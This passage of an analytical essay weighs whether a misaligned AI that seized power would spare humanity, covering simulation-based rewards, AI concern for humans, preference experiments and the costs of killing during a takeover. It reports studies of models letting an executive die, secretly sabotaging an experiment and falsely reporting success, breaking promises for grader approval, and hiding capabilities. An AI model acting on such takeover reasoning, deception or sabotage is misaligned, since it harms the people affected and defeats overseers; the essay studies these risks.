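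For an AI that reasons like this and values planets in proportion to their number, it doesn't matter how many simulations people run. A million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same as a single reward of ten million planets. Soares argued that the simulations therefore add nothing. Matolcsi agreed for that kind of AI but would run them anyway, because the first AI to take over might follow causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice would cause. Sparing people can't cause people in another branch to reward the AI, but if the AI is in a simulation, it does cause the simulators to reward it.

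### Seventy-five coin flips

Soares's main objection is that humans may keep control in too few worlds to reward AIs for sparing humanity in the others. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may be unsure whether a civilisation like ours can solve alignment, and the answer may be the same in almost every branch. Their estimate therefore doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches.

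He supposes that humanity is 75 coin flips away from success, meaning that 75 independent quantum events with even odds would all have to go the right way. That happens in 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches (about 2.6 × 10⁻²³). If people in those branches gave away every one of the 10²¹ to 10²³ stars they could reach, each branch where humanity lost would get between 0.03 and 2.6 stars.

Soares chose 75 because it is roughly where the survivors could no longer afford one star per lost world. To pay for a delay, they have to be far more common than that. If they control a share q of worlds and pay out a share f of their resources, while sparing people would lose the AI a share c, the deal benefits the AI only if qf is greater than (1 − q)c. This table gives the smallest q that would be enough, with the largest whole number of coin flips that it allows:

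| Loss to the AI | Survivors pay a ten-millionth | Survivors pay everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A month's delay (1.7 × 10⁻¹¹) | 1 in 6,000 (12 flips) | 1 in 60 billion (35 flips) |
| A year's delay (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 1 in 500 (8 flips) | 1 in 5 billion (32 flips) |
| A year's delay with aliens approaching (10⁻⁸) | 1 in 11 (3 flips) | 1 in 100 million (26 flips) |

Matolcsi thinks success is far more likely than one in 2⁷⁵, and that counting branches from today is a mistake. The civilisations offering the reward don't have to be near-copies of us, so the count could start 200 years ago and include any human civilisation similar enough to have had the same idea. They could also simulate civilisations that are worse at cooperating than their own. An AI that took over a badly run world would then have to consider that a better-run one might have succeeded and be simulating it as a test.

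He and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's view conflicts with his decision to work on AI safety. Greenblatt supposed that the chance of takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. Whether a particular person is born can depend on a tiny quantum event, so about one coin flip made that much difference, and successful branches must be far more common than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares replied that 75 was never his estimate of humanity's position. He agreed that 75 flips starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, since they could change who was born, but he guessed that 75 flips starting today wouldn't save a doomed world.

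This weakens the objection without removing it. Being within 75 flips of success isn't enough if the survivors have to be within 12. Matolcsi acknowledged that if only one branch in a billion succeeds, it becomes hard to compensate the AI for a year's delay. Going back further in time adds civilisations that could reward the AI, but as Soares pointed out, it also adds doomed populations for them to rescue. The rescuers may prefer people who resemble them more closely than we do.

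### Knowing which AI to pay

Misaligned AIs would want different things, perhaps paperclips or giant gold obelisks, and Soares doubted that survivors could work out which AI had killed their counterparts in another branch. Matolcsi answers that they don't have to in the simulation version, because they create an AI, see what it wants and reward it with that.

In acausal trade, the survivors could choose which AIs to reward at random, in proportion to how often each kind arises. Suppose 60% of misaligned AIs want paperclips and 40% want obelisks. If survivors make paperclips 60% of the time and obelisks 40% of the time, both kinds get their fair share. One commenter objected that there could be 2¹⁰⁰ kinds, far too many for one civilisation to reward. Matolcsi replied that no civilisation has to reward them all, because each can pick one kind with a quantum random number, and those in other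 branches will pick different kinds.

Soares then argued that a civilisation trying to imagine how humanity might have died would mostly imagine populations that never existed, and would spread its rewards too thinly over them to affect any real AI. He compared this with a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but almost impossible to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

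Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would side with him. They never held the contest, because Soares conceded two points while they were settling the terms. He accepted that the survivors could search their own part of the universe for real civilisations about to launch a misaligned AI and test those AIs, so they wouldn't have to invent any. He also accepted that even less accurate simulations could work if the AIs in them couldn't tell whether they were in a simulation. These concessions removed his argument that the survivors could never target their rewards well enough.

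Soares still thinks the scheme then becomes a complicated way of selling people to aliens. The survivors could tell every AI they met that they would buy back the people it had replaced, instead of hiding from it and testing it. Matolcsi would keep some simulations, in case the AI learns there are no friendly aliens within reach.

### Whether the survivors would pay

The survivors might also have better uses for their planets. Soares guessed that people could have more than twice as much fun in one big universe as in two small ones, so the trade wouldn't be worth it for them. A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible across all worlds, would also refuse, because the trade gives up ten planets to save one.

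Matolcsi grants that offering such a reward is a bad deal for a total utilitarian. But he thinks ordinary moral concern for one's friends and their children favours offering it, and that a few people could provide it from their own share of the universe without anyone else's agreement. He was also annoyed that people who warn about the deaths of children would decline to spend a billionth of humanity's resources on preventing those deaths.

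Several commenters asked why people who cared about those who had died wouldn't just recreate them in their own world, without giving an AI anything. Matolcsi admitted that preferring to save Earth in the other world may not be fully coherent, though he still wants to do it. The plan depends on people keeping this preference long after they are safe.

They can't bind themselves to it now. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise with a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books if they ever got rich. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of their money. But he softened the promise after another commenter warned that acausal trade could be dangerous and said people should commit only to thinking about it carefully. He now says he will support the plan and contribute to it if nobody finds a serious reason against it.

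### Insurance and evidential cooperation

Greenblatt suggested that the rewards might come from aliens who had faced the same danger. In a simple example, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Their inhabitants all agree that any planet that keeps control will reward the AIs on the others for sparing the people there. The agreement cuts each population's chance of dying from 50% to 12.5%, because a population now dies only if all three planets lose control.

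The agreement would be tacit, since the civilisations may never be in contact. Greenblatt relies on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan it would have wanted before it learned its situation. A civilisation that kept control of its AI would provide the reward because it would have wanted the agreement before it knew how likely it was to keep control.

Soares answered that competent civilisations could estimate their chances better before joining, and would refuse to insure humanity just as healthy people would refuse to share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already had a large tumour. The failures may also be closely linked, since the agreement saves nobody if alignment is too hard for all three planets. Greenblatt thought that even if alignment turned out to be quite hard, more than 0.1% of civilisations that look about as competent as ours would keep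 control, and that this would be enough to save the rest. Greenblatt and Soares never settled this in the comments on Matolcsi's post, though Greenblatt conceded that the case for rescuing one's own species is clearer than that for rescuing aliens.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds starts from the premise that a large enough universe contains many agents who reason in similar ways. When one of them decides to help others get what they want, its decision is evidence that similar agents are deciding the same. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news about the world, so it may help strangers because doing so would be evidence that they are helping with its own goals. No agent has to predict a particular partner or make an agreement.

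Suppose an AI can give up one planet to do something that distant agents value, and similar agents elsewhere can do ten planets' worth of good for its goals. If deciding to help raises its estimate of the chance that they will help it from 40% to 55%, it gives up one planet and gains the equivalent of 1.5 on average. It breaks even when its decision raises that estimate by ten percentage points.

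Humans would benefit if many of the agents the AI wanted to help cared about creatures like us. Evolved civilisations that had kept control of their AIs might well care. But a misaligned AI probably reasons more like other misaligned AIs than like those civilisations, so its decisions may be good evidence only about what AIs that don't value humans would decide. If so, these AIs would help each other pursue goals such as making paperclips or obelisks, and humans would gain nothing.

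One commenter on Matolcsi's post guessed that humanity had a 15% chance of surviving through evidential cooperation, and a 30% chance of surviving through insurance if nothing requiring fewer resources saved it. Nobody has tested the assumptions behind those figures.

### What the payers would buy

An AI that spared people for a reward would meet the terms using as few resources as it could, so how it treated them would depend on the terms. Matolcsi would offer ten planets for leaving everyone alone, with a deduction for each person killed in the takeover, and up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to. He would give only two if the AI left just some of the population permanently alive and free, and at most two if it killed everyone but ran their uploads in a virtual world.

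Those rewards would lead some AIs to choose uploads over living people. Suppose running uploads takes almost no resources, while leaving people on Earth means giving up one planet. If p is the probability the AI assigns to being in a simulation, uploads are worth 2p to it and living people are worth 10p − (1 − p). The AI would therefore spare living people only if p were above 1/9, or about 11%. At 5%, it would kill everyone and keep the copies. A civilisation that wanted living people would have to offer little or nothing for uploads, but then an AI that found the larger offer unconvincing would not keep the uploads either.

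Aliens and distant civilisations may not share Matolcsi's preferences. Soares suggests that members of an insurance pool might run their own simulations of the people they wanted to save, rather than go to the trouble of bargaining with a distant AI. That arrangement, like the sale of brain scans, would give the AI on Earth no reason to leave anyone alive.

### Whether the AI would reason this way in time

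The case also depends on the AI taking these arguments seriously, and Matolcsi considers it quite plausible that it wouldn't. Some people who are very shrewd in politics would never give up something real for the sake of simulators they had never seen, and an AI might be the same.

A superintelligent AI might not use an acausal decision theory. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if acausal decision theories maximise what an agent can expect by their own standards, agents who use them don't necessarily gain more material resources, so training and competition between AIs might not favour them. An AI that used causal decision theory could still respond to the simulation argument, although Greenblatt expects that others would exploit this to take everything it had.

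Timing is an even harder problem. Greenblatt notes that an AI would give up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilisations would do. Those civilisations would know this, and would have no reason to reward a choice that the reward couldn't have influenced. Matolcsi's simulations are meant to solve this problem, since an AI at this stage needs only to suspect that it is in one. But the AI would also have to change its own goals permanently before it has investigated whether the reward exists.

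Even an AI that accepted the whole argument might kill many people while taking over. Matolcsi would deduct planets from the AI's reward for those deaths, but losing a few planets matters very little to an AI trying to improve its chance of winning a universe. If the AI accepted the argument only after industrialising the Earth, it could still sell any brain scans it had kept, but there might be no living people left to spare.

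## Whether a misaligned AI would care about living humans at all

Just after a takeover, when trade and outside rewards are least likely to protect people, their survival may depend on whether the AI cares about living humans for their own sake.

Soares, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued there in 2023 about whether a misaligned AI would care about humans even slightly. Christiano says the objections might lower the probability that it would to 50% or somewhat less, but he regards a figure near zero as a joke. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that an AI wouldn't care about people in any way that would help them, though Soares hasn't tried to quantify his confidence and isn't sure he would go above 90%.

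### The many ways of caring about someone

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thinks an AI could care about people's preferences in many ways, most of which would end badly. For example, if it granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would be alive and well afterwards. If it gave a baby exactly what the baby wanted, it might never let the baby grow up.

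The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists seven ways an AI might care about people a little and still cause a bad outcome for them. In one, the AI grants every wish, so humanity dies out the first time somebody wishes for human extinction. In another, the AI counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous. In a third, it holds humanity to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

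Christiano answers that this makes caring sound much harder than it is. He imagines a weaker alien species discussing whether the humans about to arrive will murder them. One alien fears that humans will have such strong opinions about alien society that human help will be as bad as murder. Christiano thinks most people would notice that the aliens hated the help and would try something else. Some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but he considers them unusual. On his view, an AI would only have to respect people's autonomy enough not to kill them, without working out what they would want if they were wiser and better informed.

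Soares has a more gradual process in mind, in which people might agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start, because their preferences aren't very consistent. He compares this with giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they hold at the time.

The exchange changed his mind somewhat. He came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He also accepted that saying everyone would die might mislead people if it didn't mention that an AI might store their brain-states and run them later.

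Christiano has the stronger argument about survival. Living people remain in at least four of the supplement's seven examples, and in a fifth they survive as digital copies. The list is good evidence that slight concern might not give people a life they would want, but much weaker evidence that they would die.

### Where human kindness came from

Soares also argues that human kindness depends on details of our history that an AI won't share. Kind people presumably had more children because they made better allies. But a creature could also be a good ally by having a long record of honesty, letting others inspect its mind, or merging with them completely. Even creatures that did come to share their allies' goals could differ in how patient they are, how they spot fakes and what they count as cheating. An alien that differed from us in these ways might seem kind for years and then turn on its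 friends for a reason no human would have thought of.

Soares argues that the same incentives can have very different effects on minds that work differently, and his clearest example is empathy. People may understand one another by using the same parts of the brain that they use to understand themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain can easily set off something like pain. An AI may have nothing that works like human emotion, and could predict people's suffering very accurately without being moved by it. Soares doesn't claim that this proves AIs will lack empathy.

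Soares himself mentions some evidence on the other side. Sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, perhaps because people are good at detecting those who only pretend to care. That suggests real concern for others is useful in a society of roughly equal agents, but we can't infer from this whether an AI trained by a company would acquire it.

Yudkowsky gives a longer list of things that made humans kind: they needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of favours and kinship, usually lived among allies, used empathy to predict others, and had religions that reinforced morality. He takes the length of the list as a sign that kindness is a fluke. Christiano argues instead that if many separate things each make a species somewhat kinder, other minds will probably have some of them, or similar ones.

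Whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right depends on how the causes of concern combine. Suppose there are ten, and a new kind of mind has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the others. If any one is enough for slight concern, the chance of slight concern is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If all ten are needed, the chance is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. Christiano says that the causes on Yudkowsky's list look like separate contributions, and that Yudkowsky gives no reason to think they work only in combination. This seems right, but 50% may be far too high for an AI, since several of the causes involve families, tribes and the limits of human memory. At 1% each, with any one sufficient, the chance falls to about 10%, which is much lower than Christiano's estimate but still too high to ignore.

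### Whether concern would survive reflection

An AI might care about people at first and stop caring after further thought. Habryka accepts that an AI with roughly human abilities and concepts might value what existing people want. He expects this to change once the AI becomes much more capable and examines its ideas, because concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" may turn out to be confused.

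In his analogy, someone from an ancient society might be shocked that modern people do nothing for the spirits that make the plants grow. Modern people no longer think in those terms, and they don't feel that they have become callous. Similarly, an AI might conclude that true kindness gives no special treatment to whoever happened to be alive when it took over, and it might prefer beings closer to its own idea of what a human should be. Habryka thinks it more likely than not that he himself would eventually stop giving special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

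Soares gives a simpler example. Suppose an AI is nice only when there is a smiling person in front of its camera, and then notices this. It could resolve the inconsistency by being nice to everyone or to no one. The stronger feeling doesn't always determine the outcome. For example, a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it may eventually stop.

Christiano acknowledged that his original argument hadn't addressed this point. He replied that it amounts to claiming that humans who thought for long enough would wipe out a weaker species to make room for something better, which most people would find hard to believe. Greenblatt also finds this implausible. On reflection, he might decide that a copy of himself should stop running so that its resources could go to something better, but partly because he would accept that decision. He wouldn't make it for people who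 wanted to live. He also expects many agents to make commitments before they finish reflecting, and these could protect people even if the agents' original concern for them later faded.

Habryka's argument shows more convincingly that the outcome is unpredictable than that it is bad. He says that reflection would be chaotic and would lead different minds to different values. If so, some of them would presumably keep their concern for existing people. But if the AI that took over lost that concern, people would need a promise or some other protection that still held afterward.

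Concern for people could also disappear without any reflection, if AIs design their successors and those that use the fewest resources on people outcompete the rest. One commenter argued that slight concern would then survive only if the early AIs had it and learned to cooperate before competition removed it. Greenblatt replied that competition need not remove this concern, because an AI can care about people a little and still do whatever it takes to stay in power. An all-out race could still make saving people take more resources than an AI with only slight concern would give up.

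### Minds trained on human writing

Much of this argument treats an AI as if it were drawn at random from all possible minds. Several people later objected that developers do not choose at random. Developers start with a language model, which learns to imitate people of every degree of kindness by learning to continue their writing, and then reward it for being helpful and harmless. On this view, the resulting AI might well be about as kind as a typical person, or kinder, even if its developers failed to give it the goals they intended.

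Christiano similarly argued that training puts pressure on an AI to be kind. Being kind to people is a very good way for an AI to do well during training. It also learns to imitate people who are known to be kind, and everyone expects it to at least appear kind. He thinks these pressures are stronger than those that made humans kind.

Yudkowsky replies that training often produces something other than what it rewards. Evolution rewarded eating and reproducing, but humans invented ice cream and condoms. According to the supplement, an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time may not be 95% nice, since it might have many reasons to act nicely while people are watching. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would come to value something just because its training text mentions it often. If it did, they say, it would value hell about as much as heaven, unless it was also biased towards things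 people speak well of.

Whether a misaligned AI would care about humans depends partly on which stage of training influences it most. Imitating human writing probably gives a model detailed knowledge of how kind people think. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results, and developers now do a great deal of it on tasks such as programming, where kindness rarely affects the result. This training might therefore leave unchanged any slight concern for humans that the model gained from imitation.

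### Leaving people alone without valuing them

An AI might also spare people without wanting them to flourish. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much of human decency is about respecting boundaries rather than sharing values. He imagines a group of law-abiding people who spend all their own money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but most wouldn't break in and take the metal to use for something better.

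Carlsmith also discusses a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens who wanted a society quite different from the one he wanted. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't slaughter all the aliens to escape. Fridman would be in much the same position as an AI taking over from humans, and could spare the aliens without sharing their values. Carlsmith doesn't predict that AIs will behave this way, and Yudkowsky thinks they won't by default.

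A rule against interfering with people might be easier for an AI to follow than an instruction to make them happy, because the AI wouldn't have to decide what was good for them. But someone would still have to define what belongs to whom. An AI could leave every house and garden untouched and still kill everyone by taking the sunlight. Carlsmith admits that such questions are very hard, and asks, for example, whether wild animals have a right to their territory.

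A takeover seriously violates people's boundaries, so an AI that has carried one out probably doesn't respect them much. If half of all powerful AIs respect boundaries, and those that do are a hundredth as likely to take over, then only about 1% of the AIs that take over respect them. An AI might still follow a narrower rule, such as one against killing, and take power without breaking it. A takeover is very little evidence about whether an AI has slight concern for people, because an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for them has nearly as much reason to take over as one that would give up nothing.

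### What models say they prefer

Experiments on current models test some of the assumptions in this argument, though they can't settle how a superintelligent AI would behave. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. Then they looked for scores that would predict the choices, and found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three.

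To compare different goods, they fitted a curve to a model's scores for different amounts of each one:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the amount of a good, such as the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that good. Two amounts of different goods are worth the same to the model when their scores are equal. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

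These results are disturbing. An AI with GPT-4o's scores would be biased and rather selfish, but it would still give weight to every human life. The shape of the curve is also good for people, because an AI that valued its resources this way would resemble the one in the earlier example, which spared people because it cared equally about every doubling.

Mazeika and colleagues also measured patience, by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which an extra month matters less the longer the wait already is. If the same curve held over a billion years, a month's delay would reduce the value of a galaxy reached at the end of that time by about one part in 12 billion. An AI that cared slightly about living humans could easily accept that loss. But this is a huge extrapolation, from five years to a billion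 and from answers about money to an AI's plans.

The larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed in future. That opposition might lead an AI to protect its concern for people along with its other values. But Habryka's argument would still apply, because he expects the AI to lose that concern through its own thinking and to see the change as an improvement.

The wording of the questions may explain some of the results. The researchers asked which of two observations a model would prefer, so its answer could depend on what each observation implied about the rest of the world. For example, news that doctors had saved someone might be evidence about a country's healthcare. When one critic reworded the questions, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. When GPT-4o mini had to choose between saving lives and receiving $30, it chose the lives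 more than 99.9% of the time.

Newer studies have reached different conclusions about how consistent models' preferences are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the details of the options and found current models less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had reported. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 leading models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. It found that more capable models had stronger preferences and made fewer contradictory choices. But the models were choosing among questions to answer and jobs to do, and none of the choices involved anyone's survival.

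The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries, and one of its questions is which of two people the model cares about more. Such a ranking shows which of them a model prefers, but not how much it would give up for any of them.

### What models do to people who are in the way

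In 2025, Anthropic ran tests in which a model worked for a fictional company and could read its emails. The tests gave models a reason to act against the company, such as a conflicting goal or a plan to replace them. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents cover up crimes, describes the most extreme scenario, in which the company's chief technology officer was trapped in a room that was losing oxygen and heat. Models often left the officer to die by not reporting the emergency. Anthropic called the scenario highly improbable.

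This is good evidence that those models had no firm rule against letting a person die. It is weaker evidence about whether they had slight concern for people, because the model in the scenario had much to gain from the person's death. An AI that had already taken control would have far less to gain from a death. An AI with slight concern for people might kill somebody who threatened its plans and later give up a few galaxies to keep everyone else alive.

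Newer models seem to behave better on some of these tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for new failures in 2026 models and found several. In one fictional project, researchers at an AI company planned to remove some of a model's ability to describe its own inner states. The AI agent running the experiment had objected that the model would no longer be able to say it withdrew its consent, and the project's leader had overruled the agent.

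Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then reported that everything had gone well. Nine other models each interfered openly in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs. Of these nine, only Kimi K2.6 also interfered secretly, in one run.

So models sometimes act on behalf of a third party when their instructions tell them not to. The third party here was an AI, and in another scenario it was a group of human investors. GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead the investors about a payment, but in one run it later found stronger evidence of fraud and warned them after the founder had told it to stop. This is closer to the kind of evidence that would support Christiano's argument than a friendly answer to a question, because the model had to go against its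 user. But Lynch and colleagues designed their search to find striking behaviour, and they warn against reading much into the exact rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it may have been showing the testers what it thought they wanted to see.

### Whether models care or want approval

The most direct evidence on this problem comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what a model does. A model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants a high score will usually behave the same way, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

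Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents had to describe both the grader and the leaders, because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might assume that its developers wanted the same thing. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

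The researchers ran this test on two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken early and late in a training run that included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Ratio of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In this test, the late snapshot was honest mainly when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also trained models on choices between equally good programming styles, and the tendency to side with the grader again grew during training. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a separate model that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original.

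This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about nice behaviour in training. After a takeover, human graders could no longer affect the AI, so an AI that had pleased them only to protect some other goal would have no reason to continue. An AI that wanted approval for its own sake might take control of the grading, and people's lives would then affect its score only if the grading rewarded keeping them alive.

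The experiment is limited evidence because it tested a model without the safety training that developers normally add before release, and it used programming tasks, where the researchers expected the effect to be strongest. A model could want high scores most of the time and still care slightly about people. The model broke a promise in 87% of cases, which shows that the grader's approval usually outweighed honesty, but not that nothing else had any weight. If an AI cared just enough about people to give them a billionth of its resources, a few hundred runs of a test like this one would be far too few to detect it.

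### Hostility and the wish to change people

An AI's slight dislike of humans could be as decisive as slight concern for them. Christiano sets hostility aside in his argument for AI kindness, and Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks hostility is unlikely to be a large factor.

An AI must have some preference about humans in particular to either hate them or care about them, and most possible goals don't involve one. Training makes hatred the less likely of the two, because developers reward models for helping people and penalise them for threatening people, and nobody is deliberately training a leading model to hate humanity. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were strongly averse to gaining power through physical force, though some capable models were exceptions. They also found models with preferences that went against particular individuals, so models can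 come to dislike some people.

Apparent spite may also be a means to an end. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change, in order to get the decision reversed. An AI that behaves like this is dangerous while people can refuse what it wants, but it would have no more use for such attacks once it had all the power.

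An AI seems more likely to want to change people than to harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too, because its other preferences would affect what it wanted humans to be like. Humans who love nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat their hosts alive, and people who love dogs have bred them to be more obedient. One commenter on the 2023 exchange added that people learned to care for one another well partly because those they cared for badly could complain and fight back. An AI that had taken over would not be corrected in this way.

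Much of the apparent agreement that followed Soares's change of mind therefore depends on how much the AI would change people. Most people would say that humans had survived if the AI made them calmer or healthier, but Greenblatt would count them as dead if it altered them without their informed consent until little of the original person was left. An AI that cared about what people wanted, rather than about having humans of some kind, would have a reason to ask people before changing them.

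### Evidence that would change minds

More examples of models being polite or generous won't do much to change Soares's mind, because he expects models to behave well in training whether or not they care about people. He would have more reason to reconsider if a model kept protecting people when it had nothing to gain.

The method that Højmark and colleagues developed could test this, since they say it should work for other dispositions too. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward it for protecting bystanders, a second that graders reward it for ignoring them, and a third that nobody will ever grade or monitor it again. The third copy's position is the closest to that of an AI after a takeover. Each copy would then get a chance to save someone. This should take very little effort, because the disagreement is about concern that is too weak to outweigh anything important.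 If all three copies saved the person, that would be evidence for Christiano's view. If only the first did, his argument that training makes AIs kind would be much weaker.

Habryka's objection that reflection is chaotic needs a different test. Researchers could let many copies of a model examine and revise their own principles over a long period, then check whether the copies still gave weight to people who already exist. If nearly all did, reflection would look less dangerous than Habryka expects. If the copies reached very different principles, he would be right, and humanity's fate might depend on which copy took over.

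Soares's argument about empathy assumes that an AI will probably represent other minds quite differently from its own. If researchers found that a model used the same internal machinery for a person's distress as for its own setbacks, and that this affected its behavior, Soares would lose one of his main reasons for treating human kindness as a special case.

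## Whether taking and keeping power would involve mass killing

Once an AI has won control, it gives up little by sparing people, so even slight concern for them would lead it to do so. While it is still fighting for control, sparing them could mean losing everything it wants, so an AI that would gladly house eight billion people afterwards might kill a large share of them first. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubts that a tiny motive to keep people alive would prevent many deaths during the takeover, although it could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks the takeover might kill almost nobody or most of humanity, and that weaker AIs would probably kill more.

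### How much killing would improve the AI's chances

Suppose killing people would raise the AI's chance of gaining and keeping power by an amount g. If everything it could do with that power is worth 1 to it, and people's lives are worth w, it spares them when w is greater than g. With invented numbers:

| Strength of the AI | Chance of success if it spares people | Chance if it kills them | Concern needed to spare them (g) |
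| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barely enough to win | 60% | 70% | A tenth of everything it wants |
| Clearly stronger than humanity | 99.9% | 99.99% | About a thousandth |
| Overwhelming | All but 1 in 100 billion | Practically certain | A hundred-billionth |

An overwhelmingly strong AI would spare people even if their survival made up only a billionth of what it values. An AI that could barely win would have to care about them 100 million times more to do the same. A patient AI would also mind even a small risk of losing power more than it would mind delay. On Ord's figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing power is as bad for it as waiting five years.

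Christiano draws the same distinction in his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, and that it might also threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. But he expects that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make humanity harmless with far less than a trillionth of its resources, leaving much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that people would seriously inconvenience it.

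### Preventing a rival AI

Soares thinks an AI would have a reason to kill people even after it had taken control, because humans who have built one superintelligent AI could build another that might threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than detecting every attempt while clever people tried to evade the AI's monitoring, or making everything the AI built strong enough to withstand whatever they produced.

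Shulman answered that several superintelligent guards per person would take little energy. That depends on how far the AI's industry has grown. At the 1,000 watts per person assumed earlier, the guards would need 8 terawatts, about 40% of all the energy humanity uses today. An AI that had only just taken control couldn't spare that much. By the time its industry was large enough to warm Earth by 12°C, the guards would take about 0.04% of its energy. So Shulman is right about an established AI, but not about one in its first months in control.

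Until then, the AI could take control of the large data centres and the few factories that can make advanced chips, which would be much simpler than guarding everybody. Training a powerful AI takes a great many of these chips, so this would remove most of the danger of a rival without harming anyone. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that the AI could go further and destroy all human technology, since eight billion people living as their ancestors did 200,000 years ago would not build a rival soon. The commenter conceded that most people today depend on global supply chains to survive. Destroying all technology could therefore kill billions of people and still leave many alive.

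Another commenter argued that a superintelligent AI faces more danger from the successors it builds itself than from anything humans could build. Someone replied that it could face both dangers at once. Still, Soares's argument shows only that killing people is easier than guarding them, which is reason enough for an indifferent AI to kill them. An AI that cared slightly about people would also consider how much easier killing them is. Once guarding them takes a negligible share of its energy, that depends on how much risk remains. If guarded people still had a one-in-a-million chance of building a successful rival, an AI that valued their survival at only a billionth of what it stood to lose would not spare them.

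### Why a war might start

As Barnett argues, humans and an AI would usually both do better to settle than to fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein uses the standard bargaining model of war to examine whether they would settle. In the model, two sides compete for resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability p, fighting destroys a share d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. The AI can therefore expect p(1 − d) from a war, and humans (1 − p)(1 − d).

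If the AI has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both sides than fighting.

In the model, the two sides stay at peace only if they roughly agree about who would win a war. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while humans think it has a 30% chance. Each side then expects to get 56% from a war, and no deal can give both of them that much. In general, no deal is acceptable to both sides when the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the human estimate of that chance by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points in this example.

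Goldstein expects disagreements of that size to be unusually likely. Test scores are a poor guide to whether a model would win a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Weapons that kill people may not damage software. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent. If they put their own chance of winning at 100%, they won't offer the AI a share of more than 20%, and it will fight if it thinks its chance of winning is above 25%.

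Either side might bluff too. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds that even an AI that shares human values can benefit from bluffing. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding abilities is easy enough, every highly capable AI benefits from hiding its own. Tests would then stop revealing how capable an AI is just when people most needed to know.

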